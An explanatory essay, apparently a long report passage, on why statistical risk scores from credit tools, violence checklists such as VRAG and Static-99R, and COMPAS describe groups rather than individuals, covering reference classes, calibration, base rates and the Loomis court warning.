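# When AI scores built from group data are read as judgements of individuals

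## What a score about a person is made of

Courts, banks, schools and employers use computer programs to rate people. Some estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, or how likely a loan applicant is to miss repayments. Others estimate exam grades, fitness for a job, personality, age or looks. Some are short formulas that add up a few weighted items, while others are large neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots. All of them draw on records of what other people did or how somebody described them. A score is the number, grade or band that a tool gives to one person.

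A score is an estimate based on data about a group, even though it appears next to one person's name. A judge or loan officer who treats it as a finding about that person is misreading it, and better software would not correct that mistake.

### From past cases to a number

Developers of a rating tool start with past cases with known outcomes. For a loan tool, these might be people who borrowed money five years ago, each marked as having repaid or defaulted. The developers pick features, which are recorded facts such as income, debts and earlier missed payments. A computer then fits a rule by searching for the weights, or the sequence of yes-or-no splits, that best predict the known outcomes from the features. When someone new applies, a clerk enters the same facts about them and the rule returns a number.

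In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a dispute over a German credit agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) described the assumption behind this procedure. The agency assigns a person to a group of people with comparable characteristics who behaved in a certain way, and predicts that the person will behave similarly.

Every such prediction involves a choice about how to describe the person. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) separates this description (the "abstraction") from the rule that turns it into a number (the "predictor"). In its medical example, doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. Presumably they described her as a woman with a particular genetic mutation and looked up how often such women develop the disease. Other doctors could have used different categories and looked up the rate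 for a different group.

Now take an invented lender with 1,000 borrowers. Its tool puts 200 of them in a band called "high risk". After the loans have run their course, the books look like this:

| Group | Borrowers | Defaulted | Repaid | Group rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "High risk" band | 200 | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| Everyone else | 800 | 80 | 720 | 10% |
| All borrowers | 1,000 | 160 | 840 | 16% |

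The group rate is the share of people with the same score, or the same traits, for whom the outcome occurred. The 16% in the bottom row is the base rate, which is how common default is before anyone knows anything about the particular borrower.

The tool identifies a real difference in risk, since people in the high-risk band default four times as often as the rest. The lender can correctly say, "Of people with this score, 40% defaulted." But it is easy to go from that to "this person is a defaulter", which is false for 120 of the 200 people in the band, who repaid their loans. The other band contains just as many defaulters as the high-risk one.

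The 40% describes the group of 200, though even a careful reader may take it for a tendency the system found by examining this person. The records would look the same whether each of the 200 had a 40% chance of default or 80 were bound to default and 120 were bound to repay. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) makes this point with rain. No record of wet and dry days can distinguish a world where every day has a one-half chance of rain from one where somebody fixed the wet days in advance, at random. Statisticians still dispute whether a single person has a true probability at all.

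The 40% can still help the lender predict how many loans will default. A tool is calibrated if, among people given a score of 40%, the outcome occurs for about 40%, and likewise for its other scores. Höltgen uses a broader definition, in which the predictions for a set of cases add up to the number of events that occur. The lender's predictions add up to 200 × 0.4 + 800 × 0.1 = 160 defaults, which matches the actual number. A lender who knows this total in advance can set its interest rates and reserves. Höltgen stresses that calibration gives the number of events but not which cases they will occur in, which is enough only for someone who cares equally about each case. That is roughly the position of a lender with 200 similar loans, but not of a borrower with one.

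### One borrower, three figures

Suppose the lender sorts the 200 high-risk files by job stability and gets two groups of 100. In the stable group 25 people defaulted, and in the unstable group 55 did. One of the 200 people has worked for the same employer for eight years on yearly contracts, which a clerk could record as either stable or unstable. This person's figure is 40% if the lender ignores job stability, 25% if the clerk records "stable" and 55% if the clerk records "unstable".

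Each figure is calibrated. Of the people given 40%, 40% defaulted, and the same match holds for the 25% and 55% figures. A tool that assigned all 1,000 borrowers the overall default rate of 16% would also be calibrated, so calibration is not a basis for choosing among the figures.

Accuracy helps somewhat. A standard measure is squared error, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), averaged over everyone. The tool that gives everybody 16% has an error of about 0.134. The two bands reduce it to 0.120, and the job split to about 0.116. More detail improves the forecasts on average, but a perfect tool would score zero, so even the job split leaves much uncertain about who will default.

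If the lender keeps splitting the group to match the person more closely, it eventually has too few people to calculate a stable default rate. One extra default raises the rate by one percentage point in a group of 100, but by twenty points in a group of five. Roth and colleagues give the example of an insurer that wants to know a woman called Alice's risk of dying within a year. The insurer can compare her with women of her age and blood pressure. It could also use her weight, job, marital status or vaccination history, and different selections will generally give different figures. Using everything known about her leaves too few women to estimate her risk from. The reference class is the set of people someone is compared with to obtain a probability, and the reference class problem is that there is no agreed way to choose it.

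*The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) reviews evidence that valid medical prediction methods can give the same patient very different risks. Its explanation is that a patient may have no single "true" risk.

The problem also undercuts a common defence of risk scores. Scholars of algorithmic fairness often recommend calibrating a tool separately within each racial group, arguing that a score will then "mean the same thing" whoever receives it. The philosopher Lily Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, responds with an invented table of eight equal-sized groups, sorted by race, age and sex, in which everyone has a score of 8. Emily is white, 20 and female. The outcome occurs for 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women and 70% of 20-year-old white women. Although the tool is calibrated by race and by age,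 the meaning of Emily's 8 still depends on which of these groups is used to interpret it.

Adding more groups to a calibration test cannot make an imperfect tool calibrated within every group, because one can always form a group from its errors. The lender's 120 high-risk borrowers who repaid are such a group, since each had a predicted default risk of 40% and none defaulted.

Roth and colleagues reply to a related worry, that two equally good models might disagree about the same people and leave no reason to prefer either. If two models disagree substantially about many people, one can group a large number of those people together, count their outcomes, and show that at least one model is wrong. Repairing that model and repeating the test brings the two into near agreement for nearly everyone. This is a good answer to the charge that any figure is as good as any other. It helps less with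 the few people on whom the models still differ, and Roth and colleagues promise only that the models will agree, which may happen well before they are accurate. Hu grants that such methods can improve accuracy but denies that they determine what one person's score means, and seems right about that.

### How facts about the person should move the figure

Lenders rarely have only a band to go on. They may also hold individuating information, meaning facts about the particular person as opposed to facts about a group that the person belongs to. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the correction that such a fact deserves. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

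$$\frac{P(D\mid E)}{P(\text{not }D\mid E)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not }D)}\times\frac{P(E\mid D)}{P(E\mid \text{not }D)}$$

*D* is default and *E* is the new evidence. The last fraction measures how much more common the evidence is among defaulters than among people who repay.

The lender's base rate of default is 16%, which is odds of 16 to 84. If an applicant's file contains something four times as common among defaulters as among borrowers who repay, such as a recent emergency loan, the odds become 64 to 84. That is a 64 in 148 chance of default, or about 43%. Even with this strong evidence, the applicant is more likely to repay than to default.

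A loan officer who hears that some evidence is "four times as common among defaulters" may take the odds of default to be four to one, or 80%. This is base-rate neglect, because it ignores that repayers outnumbered defaulters by more than five to one to begin with. The opposite error is to keep the group figure despite evidence about the individual. For example, a borrower in a high-risk band, where the odds of default are 80 to 120, may have clear proof of a stable job. In that band, 25 of the 80 defaulters had stable jobs, compared with 75 of the 120 repayers, so the proof is half as common among defaulters. That lowers the odds to 40 to 120, a 25% chance of default, but an officer making this error would still use 40%.

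Economists use a similar calculation for quantities such as skill. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, set out a model by the economist Edmund Phelps in which an employer sees a worker's test score and the average of the worker's group:

$$\hat q=(1-\gamma)\,\alpha+\gamma\,y$$

Here $\hat q$ is the estimate of skill, $\alpha$ is the group average and $y$ is the person's own test score. The weight $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the reliability of the test, meaning the share of the variation in test scores that comes from real differences in skill. When the test is less reliable, the employer knows less about the person and the estimate depends more on the group average. For example, if two applicants both score 70, but one is from a group that averages 50 and the other from a group that averages 40, a test with reliability 0.25 gives estimates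 of 55 and 47.5. A test with reliability 0.9 gives estimates of 68 and 67.

The distinction between facts about a person and facts about a group is not sharp. The economist Lester Thurow defined statistical discrimination as judging people on the average characteristics of their groups rather than on their own. Aigner and Cain objected that a test score may itself refer to a group, namely everyone with that score. Similarly, the borrower's steady job is a fact about the borrower, but its effect on the odds comes from counting 200 other people. When a tool uses individuating information statistically, it places the person in a narrower group.

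Features still differ in how much they reflect the person's conduct. *Is your model predicting the past?* (2022) contrasts loan predictions based on the effects of a borrower's behaviour with those that restate the borrower's background, and likens the latter to stereotyping. Borrowers cannot change where they grew up, though they can catch up on missed payments.

### Averages of places and beliefs about groups

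Some features describe the applicant's area rather than the applicant. A lender might use the average income or default rate of a postcode, which can lead to a different mistake, assuming that a correlation between areas is just as strong between individuals. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist W. S. Robinson measured the link between race and illiteracy in the 1930 United States census in two ways. Across the nine census divisions, the percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents had a correlation of .946, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. Across individual people, the correlation was .203. About 16% of Black people aged ten and over were illiterate, compared with just under 3% of white people, so most people in both groups could read.

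For immigrants, the correlations across divisions and across persons had opposite signs. Divisions with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy (a correlation of −.619), even though foreign-born people were more often illiterate than native-born people, roughly 10% against 3% (a correlation across persons of +.118). Both can be true because a division's totals show how many residents are foreign-born and how many are illiterate, but not how many are both. Robinson concluded that correlations between areas cannot substitute for correlations between persons. Later writers used the term "ecological fallacy" for the mistake of inferring how traits are related in individuals from how averages are related across groups.

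The invented lender avoided this fallacy in arriving at its 40% because it counted actual borrowers. It would have committed the fallacy if it had marked down renters because districts with many renters had many defaults.

People also hold beliefs about group rates. A stereotype is a belief that links a group to a trait, and it may be accurate, exaggerated or false as a statement about the group. Statistical discrimination is treating a person differently because of what one believes about their group's average, using that belief to fill gaps in what one knows about the person. It does not require hostility. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, trace the idea to two articles that scholars often cite together although they explain different things. Phelps, in 1972, took a difference between groups as given and asked how an employer with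 imperfect information would respond to it. Kenneth Arrow, in 1973, showed how a belief could create the difference. If employers expect few skilled workers in a group, its members gain less from paying for training, so fewer of them train and the expectation comes true.

Economists studying discrimination long assumed that people's beliefs about groups were correct. Aigner and Cain's reason was that an employer who persistently misjudges a group pays the wrong wages and loses out to competitors who judge better. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (2019), Bohren, Haggag and colleagues reviewed papers on discrimination published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018, and found that fewer than 7% allowed for mistaken beliefs. As an example of a mistaken stereotype, they note that somebody may wrongly conclude that most Floridians are old because Florida has a larger share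 of old people than the rest of the country.

Statistical discrimination is accurate or inaccurate depending on whether it rests on a correct belief about the group average. If the invented lender refuses all 100 high-risk applicants with unstable jobs because 55% of them would default, its belief is accurate, but it still turns away 45 people who would have repaid. If it believes the figure is 80%, its belief is inaccurate. Competition may not correct this mistake. Bohren and colleagues point out that some decisions produce little or no feedback, and a lender that refuses everyone in a group never learns how many would have repaid. Correct information can help with a mistaken belief but has no obvious effect on dislike of a group. Researchers who assume that beliefs are accurate will mistake the effects of a wrong belief for dislike.

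### General evidence and evidence about the case

Scientists mostly study groups, while a trial court has to decide what happened in one case. Research may establish that benzene causes leukaemia, but the court must decide whether benzene caused this plaintiff's leukaemia. Courts faced this problem with expert testimony long before they encountered algorithms. Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014) named it group-to-individual inference, or G2i, in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*.

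The three legal scholars divide expert evidence into "framework" evidence, which describes a general finding, and "diagnostic" evidence, which applies that finding to the case at hand. A sound framework is necessary for a valid diagnosis but does not guarantee one. Their clearest example is research on eyewitnesses. Psychologists have good evidence that people identify strangers less reliably when a weapon is in view, or when witness and suspect are of different races. Almost all researchers in the field agree that an expert cannot use these findings to declare a particular identification mistaken, or to put its chance of being accurate at, say, 27%.

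Judges have not been consistent about whether an expert should address the particular witnesses in a case. In *United States v. Smith* (2009), a federal court let an expert explain the research but barred any discussion of the witnesses. In *State v. McLean* (2007), a North Carolina appeals court upheld the exclusion of an expert who had not assessed the particular witnesses. Faigman and colleagues want courts to rule separately on testimony about general research and testimony about the individuals in a case, which would at least make a judge notice when an expert moves from one to the other.

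The need to make yes-or-no decisions pushes people to read scores as judgements of individuals. A weather forecaster can stop at a 60% chance of rain, but a court must decide guilty or not guilty, liable or not liable, as the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *G2i Knowledge Brief* (2017) observes. A lender must also approve a loan or refuse it, and once a refusal is on file, it is easy to forget that the score behind it was only a probability.

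In these terms, the lender's 40% is framework evidence, but printing it beside an applicant's name makes it look diagnostic. The same can happen to any score, so three questions apply to each one: what the number summarises (whose past cases, what outcome and which features), who reads it and as what, and what label it carries. The label is the wording attached to the number that indicates what kind of number it is or what it cannot show. The invented lender's number summarises 200 loans. A loan officer may read it as a fact about the applicant's character. Its label is "high risk", with no mention of the 120 who repaid.

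## Violence risk tests and the dispute over individual probabilities

Courts and parole boards sometimes detain people because of what they might do. The psychologists and psychiatrists who advise them often use short checklists that turn facts about a person into a score. Two well-known examples are the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), which has 12 items, and Static-99, which has 10 items and is meant for men charged with or convicted of a sexual offence. In 2007 the psychologists Hart, Michie and Cooke argued that a court can learn almost nothing about any one person from such tests. Their statistics were wrong, but the concern about judging individuals from group data remains.

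### From answers to a rate

Static-99R, a revision of Static-99 with new points for age, shows how the tests work. An assessor takes most of the answers from criminal records. On the *Static-99R Coding Form*, a man gets 1 point if he will be under 35 when released, 0 if he will be 35 to 39, −1 if he will be 40 to 59, and −3 if he will be 60 or older. He also gets one point each if he has never lived with a partner for two years, if he had a victim outside his family, and if he had a victim who was a stranger.

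A hypothetical man of 30 who has never lived with a partner, whose only victim was a woman he did not know, and who gets no points on the other items would have a total of 4. *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021), the current guide for users of the test, labels totals of 4 and 5 "Above average risk". It gives a five-year rate of 9.2% for a total of 4, meaning that about 9 in 100 men with that total are charged with or convicted of a new sexual offence within five years. The rate comes from a curve fitted to the records of 7,244 men in 12 samples, 483 of whom reoffended. If the same man were 41, his total would be 2, with the label "Average risk" and a rate of 4.6%.

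The VRAG works in a similar way. Its developers chose and weighted the items by how well they separated people who went on to commit violence from those who did not. They grouped the total scores into nine categories and counted how many people in each committed further violence. Of 618 violent offenders, 192 (31%) committed another violent act during a follow-up of up to ten years. Hart, Michie and Cooke added the last two columns of the table.

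| VRAG category | People | Violent again | Group rate | 95% interval, group | 95% interval, "individual" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 0% | 0–26% | 0–79% |
| 2 | 71 | 6 | 8% | 4–17% | 0–82% |
| 3 | 101 | 12 | 12% | 7–20% | 0–84% |
| 4 | 111 | 19 | 17% | 11–25% | 1–86% |
| 5 | 116 | 41 | 35% | 27–44% | 3–91% |
| 6 | 96 | 42 | 44% | 34–54% | 4–93% |
| 7 | 74 | 41 | 55% | 44–66% | 7–96% |
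| 8 | 29 | 22 | 76% | 58–88% | 12–99% |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 100% | 70–100% | 21–100% |

### A margin of error for one person

The 35% in category 5 comes from 116 people, and another 116 would probably have given a slightly different figure. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true group rate in, say, 95% of samples. Hart, Michie and Cooke used a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

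$$\frac{\hat\theta+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of people observed, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For category 5, $\hat\theta$ is 0.353 and $n$ is 116. The numerator is then 0.370 ± 0.089 and the denominator is 1.033, so the interval runs from 27% to 44%. This is a standard use of the formula. Because many of the intervals overlapped, the three psychologists concluded that the VRAG distinguishes only three levels of risk (categories 1 to 4, 5 to 7, and 8 to 9).

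They then looked for the margin of error for a single person. They admitted that no standard method would give one, and used what they called an ad hoc procedure, keeping the rate at 35% and setting $n$ to 1. The top line becomes 2.27 ± 2.14 and the bottom line 4.84, which gives an interval from 3% to 91%. They took this to mean one can be 95% certain that the person's probability of violence lies in that range. They found intervals about as wide for the other categories and judged the results for individuals "virtually meaningless". They wrote that professionals should at best be extremely cautious with these tests and at worst stop using them.

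The wide intervals come from the formula used to calculate them. The midpoint of Wilson's interval is a weighted average of the observed rate and 50%, with weights of $n$ and $z^2$, or about 3.84. With 116 people, the observed rate gets 97% of the weight. With $n$ set to 1, it gets only 21%, and the fixed 50% gets the rest. Suppose a perfect test put people into two categories of a million each, and nobody in the first but everybody in the second became violent. The "individual" intervals would still be 0–79% and 21–100%, which overlap. Since this method produces overlapping intervals even for a perfect test, it cannot show that the VRAG is a poor one.

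Two other specialists, DeClue and Zavodny, nevertheless cited the later version of the argument when they advised colleagues not to report any estimates of individual risk.

### Betting on pennies

The psychiatrist Douglas Mossman answered in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities* (2015) with a story about an aunt who leaves her nieces, Mary and Kathy, nine jars of pennies. Each evening a relative draws pennies from the jars, says which jar each came from, and puts it back. The sisters bet on whether each penny came from the Denver mint. One names a price for a ticket that pays $1 for a Denver penny and nothing otherwise, and the other decides whether to buy or sell at that price. After 618 draws, their results match the VRAG table exactly. For example, 41 of the 116 draws from the fifth jar produced Denver pennies.

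Mary should price a ticket on the next penny from that jar at about 35 cents. At 50 cents, Kathy would expect to gain by selling her the ticket, and at 20 cents, by buying it. Mary can protect herself only by naming her best estimate of the share of Denver pennies. That estimate comes entirely from a group of past draws, but it is exactly what she needs to bet on one penny. If she believed she knew only that the chance was between 3% and 91%, she would have no basis for a price and would be ignoring 116 draws.

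Mossman treats a probability as a guide to action under uncertainty. Mary does not forecast whether the next penny will come from Denver, and one draw cannot prove her price wrong. In his view, Hart and his colleagues confused how sure one can be of a single yes-or-no outcome with the probability one should give it, as their own card example shows. A player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond, so the chance of winning is 75%. Hart and his colleagues calculated an interval of 74–76% for 10,000 deals but 12–99% for a single deal. The chance of winning a single deal is still 75%, even though the player cannot be confident of winning it, and a ticket that pays $1 for a win is worth 75 cents. The 12–99% interval would suit someone who knew nothing about packs of cards and had to estimate the chance from one draw. Even then, the card drawn would have to be a quarter diamond, which is impossible.

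The law often requires this kind of probability. Some American states allow the confinement of people found "likely to engage in acts of sexual violence", which is a judgement about probability. Mossman also mentions a man of 50 who learns that half the people with his diagnosis die within five years. The man cannot tell which half he is in, but he would be unwise to buy an annuity that starts paying when he is 65.

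The sisters bet hundreds of times, so their gains and losses even out, whereas a prisoner has one hearing. Skeem and Monahan (2011), in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*, use an example from the psychologists Grove and Meehl to argue that group rates can still matter to a single decision. A dictator makes you play Russian roulette once and lets you choose between a revolver with one bullet in six chambers and a revolver with five. The odds clearly matter, even though there will be only one shot. The example is convincing on that point, but in it the person who chooses the gun also bears the risk. When a judge relies on a rate of 35%, someone else bears the harm of a mistaken detention. Mossman does not claim that good betting odds justify locking anyone up, and he agrees with readers who object to that on moral grounds.

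In the story, Mary's next penny comes from the jar that produced her data, but in practice a defendant may come from a different country or decade than the people whose records were used to build the test. Mossman questions whether the test developers' data are as relevant to every defendant as Mary's draws are to her next penny.

### Why the formula could not have worked

Hanson and Howard (2010) raised a different objection to the same argument. Hanson helped develop Static-99, so he had a stake in the outcome, but the point is easy to check. A person either commits another offence or does not. If the probability is anywhere between 5% and 95%, a range that is 95% sure to contain the outcome has to include both possibilities. The range would therefore be the same for a good test, a bad test or a psychiatrist's unaided judgement. According to Skeem and Monahan, Hanson and Howard concluded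 that the argument, if sound, would count against using any evidence-based risk procedure for any individual.

The fullest technical reply came from the statisticians Imrey and Dawid (2015), who took no position on whether courts should use the tests. Their paper, *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, identifies several faults in setting $n$ to 1. First, one person either reoffends or does not, so the 35% reoffending rate entered in the formula could never be observed. Second, the formula relies on an approximation that fails in tiny samples. With one real person, it gives an interval of 0–79% if that person does not reoffend and 21–100% if they do. When the true risk is 20%, only the first interval contains it, so the "95%" interval contains the true risk only 80% of the time.

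Their most important objection is that changing $n$ does not change what the formula estimates. With 116 people, it estimates the rate in category 5. With fewer people, it estimates the same rate less precisely. With one person, it would still estimate the group rate, not anything specific to that person.

Imrey and Dawid distinguish two meanings of "her risk". An individualized risk is the rate in a group of people who resemble her in certain respects, such as having the same VRAG category. An individual risk would be her own tendency to reoffend, which might differ from that of others in the category. The tests provide only the individualized risk. The usual data cannot reveal individual risks, because each person contributes a single outcome. As with the lender's 200 high-risk borrowers, the records look the same whether everyone in a group has a 60% risk or 60% are certain to reoffend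 and 40% are certain not to. Adding more people with one outcome each would not distinguish these two cases.

Following the same people repeatedly would show whether their outcomes were fixed or each person had a 60% risk. Over five periods, people with fixed outcomes would each give the same result every time, while most people with a 60% risk would give mixed results. Doctors can make such repeated observations of migraines or epileptic seizures. Nobody would repeatedly release prisoners to see how often they attacked someone, so this information does not exist for violence. Without further assumptions, there is therefore no valid interval for a prisoner's individual risk, not even a very wide one.

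The overlap between the group intervals depends partly on how they are calculated. Hart, Michie and Cooke calculated an interval for each VRAG category separately, although the observed rates rise at every step. Imrey and Dawid fitted a single rising curve to all nine categories using logistic regression, a standard method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to a score. This narrowed the interval for category 5 from 27–44% to 27–35% and made five levels of risk distinguishable instead of three. The gain depends on assuming that the curve has the right shape. Category 5's observed rate of 35% is at the top of its new interval, and category 9's observed rate of 100% is well above its new interval of 76–89%. Category 9 contained only nine people, so the curve may be a better guide to its risk than the observed rate, but the data cannot show whether it is.

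### The regression version

Hart and his colleagues partly conceded the point about Wilson's formula and turned to regression. Cooke and Michie (2010) used data on 255 offenders and borrowed a formula for predicting a new measurement on a continuous scale. The formula requires an estimate of how far individual results scatter around the fitted line, but reoffending is a yes-or-no outcome and has no scatter of that kind.

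Hart and Cooke (2013) used a sounder method on a small dataset of 90 men convicted of sexually related crimes in Canada, 16 of whom were investigated, charged or convicted again. They fitted a regression to four scores for each man and calculated an interval around his estimated risk. The intervals overlapped almost completely, even between men with high and low scores, and Hart and Cooke again concluded that such tests cannot give precise estimates for individuals.

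Hart and Cooke had published their computer code, which showed Imrey and Dawid that the intervals were ordinary confidence intervals for the reoffending rate among people with the same test scores. They were wide because the model was fitted to data with only 16 reoffenders, and they would narrow with more data. Anyone can check this by running the program with each man counted ten or a hundred times. The wide intervals are a good reason not to build a test on 90 people, but they have no bearing on tests built on thousands.

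So the claim that these tests' margins of error make them useless for individuals fails in both versions. Several of Hart, Michie and Cooke's other claims hold up. Some published rates were based on very few people, and a category's rate does not show which of its members will reoffend. They also noted that tests with 10 or 12 items almost certainly leave out relevant facts, so people in the same category may differ a good deal in risk, though they had no data that could show how much.

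### People with the same score

Missed court dates offer a way to find out, since many people are arrested, released and summoned more than once. Lum, Dunson and Johndrow (2021), in *Closer than they appear*, studied about 463,000 Kentucky arrests between mid-2014 and the end of 2018 that were followed by release before trial. The person missed at least one court date in 20.7% of them. Kentucky's courts already used the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that sorted people into six groups by their risk of missing court.

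Their model gives each person a probability of missing court on each occasion:

$$P_{ij}=\Phi(\mu+x_{ij}\beta+\tau\theta_i)$$

Here $i$ stands for the person and $j$ for the occasion. The facts on file, such as age, pending cases and earlier missed dates, are $x_{ij}$, and $\beta$ holds their weights, which are the same for everyone. An ordinary risk tool uses only these facts and weights, so two people with the same file get the same probability. The new term, $\theta_i$, stands for whatever makes this person more or less likely to miss court than others with the same file. The number $\tau$ sets how large these personal differences are across the population, $\mu$ is a starting level, and $\Phi$ converts the total into a probability. The method is Bayesian, so it starts with loose assumptions about all the unknown numbers and revises them using the data. If people with similar files repeatedly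 behave differently, the estimate of $\tau$ goes up.

It came out at about 0.45. At that value, among people whose files point to a 20% chance of missing court, someone whose personal term is one standard deviation above the middle has a chance of about 35%, and someone one standard deviation below has about 10%. Roughly a third of people are further from the middle than that, and nothing in their files distinguishes them.

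People in higher risk groups still generally missed court more often. In the 2018 arrests, which Lum and colleagues had set aside for testing, the share who missed court rose from 8% in the lowest group to 12%, 18%, 26% and 36% in the next four, and was also 36% in the highest. But the probability that a person's own risk fell within their assigned group's range was only 0.25. The best set of new groups that Lum and colleagues created from their own model raised this to 0.39.

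That figure makes the errors look worse than they are, because the middle groups cover narrow ranges. The second covers roughly 11% to 15%, so someone placed there with a true risk of 16% counts as misplaced. Larger errors matter more, and the model gives people in the top group a 17% probability that their own risk belongs in one of the bottom three. Lum and colleagues also found that only 7% of arrests could be classed as clearly above or below a 25% risk, with the person's whole 95% range on one side of it. More observation would narrow the range slowly, taking around 100 releases to reduce it to ten percentage points for someone with a 20% risk.

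The difference can matter to a judge's decision. Imagine a group in which 35% miss court. If everyone in it has a risk close to 35%, a judge might be willing to detain them all. If a quarter have a risk below 20% and another quarter above 50%, the same judge might refuse, because some of those detained would very likely have turned up. The group rate and its confidence interval are the same in both situations. The Kentucky evidence suggests that the second is closer to the truth.

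This evidence has limits. The model assumes that a person's unexplained tendency stays the same over the years, and it counts a single missed appointment the same as running away. The estimate of $\tau$ depends on people who were arrested more than once, while about 142,000 people in the data used to build the model had only one arrest followed by release. Lum and colleagues tried a quite different assumption about how the personal terms are distributed and got much the same results. They argue that letting tendencies change over time would only add uncertainty, which seems likely. Whether violence varies as much among people with the same score is unknown, for the reason Imrey and Dawid gave.

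*Obtaining more precise risk estimates from Static-99R STABLE-2007 combinations* reports that predictions improve when assessors add a second test, STABLE-2007, to Static-99R. This is some direct evidence that men with the same Static-99R total differ in ways that assessors can measure and that affect how often they reoffend.

### Which group gives the rate

Even a perfectly estimated group rate doesn't settle which group to use. In Hu's example, described earlier, a tool was calibrated by race and by age, but the rate for Emily's score of 8 depended on how she was described. Comparing two people is harder still. Jamal, a 35-year-old Black man, also has a score of 8. By race, both have a rate of 80%. By sex, his rate is 92.5% and hers is 67.5%. By race, age and sex together, his is 80% and hers is 70%. The tool's calibration by race gives a judge no reason to prefer the comparison by race.

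Hu also raises a dilemma for anyone who says that a judge can learn what a score means from its calibration. The judge can rely on calibration by race only if race is the right reference class for every person scored. But a judge who could find the right reference class could simply look up its rate, and would not need calibration. Calibration could be defended as a protection for groups rather than a guarantee for individuals, but Hu replies that people with misleading scores will take little comfort in hearing that the scores are right on average for one of the groups they belong to. That is true, but a test that consistently overstated the risk of one racial group would still have a serious fault, and Hu allows that calibration may have other justifications.

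Users of Static-99R face the problem directly because the test offers two sets of rates. For the invented man with a total of 4, the five-year rate is 9.2% in ordinary samples and 17.3% in samples of men whom officials had already picked out as having high risks and needs. Helmus and colleagues advise evaluators to use the ordinary samples in most cases and to choose the other set only if risk factors outside the test justify it. The choice leaves room for partisanship. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015), in *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, surveyed 109 experts and found that they reported results differently depending on which side they usually worked for.

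The rates also vary from place to place and over time. *Can evaluators be confident in the relative risk differences*, a summary of research by Lee and Hanson, reports that base rates differed between samples more than chance would explain, while the relative differences between scores were stable. The test is therefore better at ranking men than at giving each a percentage. The *Static-99R Coding Rules* describe the rates published in 2003 as "outdated and obsolete". A man assessed with those rates could have received a different percentage later even if he had not changed.

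### How a report should word the result

The developers of Static-99R have moved towards wording that refers explicitly to the group. An earlier version of the *Static-99R Coding Form* supplied sentences for evaluators to copy. For the lowest total, these sentences described Static-99R as a test "which predicts sexual recidivism", said that the offender had scored in the low range, and gave the reoffending rate for others with the same score.

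The suggested text in the 2021 workbook describes the test as a way to rank men by relative risk. It states rates as how many "out of 100 individuals with the same risk score" would face a new charge or conviction and how many would not. Several versions add that the man's risk "may be higher or lower" than the test indicates, because the test leaves out some relevant factors. Helmus, the workbook's first author, has separately urged evaluators to be "humble and circumspect" about percentages, if they report them at all.

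This wording fits the evidence well. It presents the rate as a fact about 100 men, without saying which of them the man in court resembles, and avoids false precision about his own risk. It is weaker on the spread within a score, since "higher or lower" doesn't show by how much. Lum and colleagues would go further and tell decision-makers that confidence in any one person's risk group is usually low.

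The workbook offers its texts as examples that evaluators do not have to use, and they vary in how much they disclose. It also warns that everyday labels carry biases and emotional reactions, and that readers tend to see more risk in a label than in a percentage. It therefore encourages evaluators to write "Level IVb" instead of "Well above average risk", or at least alongside it. Yet the shortest text, meant for readers who already know the test, gives only the total, the level and the label. For a man with a total of 6, it omits the longest version's statement that 80 to 84 of every 100 men with his score face no new charge or conviction for a sexual offence within five years.

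## The COMPAS score and the warning ordered in State v. Loomis

Evaluators who use Static-99R can choose how to explain that a rate describes a group, but Wisconsin allows less choice with COMPAS. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial risk tool whose scores appear in reports that judges read before sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ordered that every report containing these scores carry a written warning, which includes the statement that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. The court also allowed judges to continue using the scores when they sentence individuals.

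### What an 8 means

COMPAS rates risk from 1 to 10. Northpointe, which developed it, explains the method in its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012). The software multiplies facts about a person by weights and adds the results. To rate the risk of violence, it uses the person's age, their age at first arrest, and scores for past violence, past failures to comply with supervision, and problems with education and work. The weights reflect how strongly each item was linked to later offences in Northpointe's data.

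The software then compares the total with the totals of a norm group, a sample of offenders Northpointe has already scored. It ranks the norm group from lowest to highest and divides it into ten roughly equal parts, called deciles. A score of 8 means that about 70% of the norm group have lower totals and about 20% have higher ones.

A COMPAS score of 8 is a person's rank relative to a norm group, not the probability that they will reoffend. If only 5% of the norm group ever reoffended, a tenth of its members would still score 10. Northpointe labels scores of 8 to 10 "high", so about three in ten people in the norm group count as high risk whether or not they reoffend.

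The rank also depends on the choice of norm group, so a change of group could move a person to a different decile even if nothing about that person had changed. Northpointe offered eight groups, which separated men from women and people in prison or jail from those on probation. According to the guide, a low rank among very violent offenders does not necessarily mean a low risk of violence. A Wisconsin draft, *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, used about 21,000 assessments from 2012 and 2013 to identify the best comparison group for the state.

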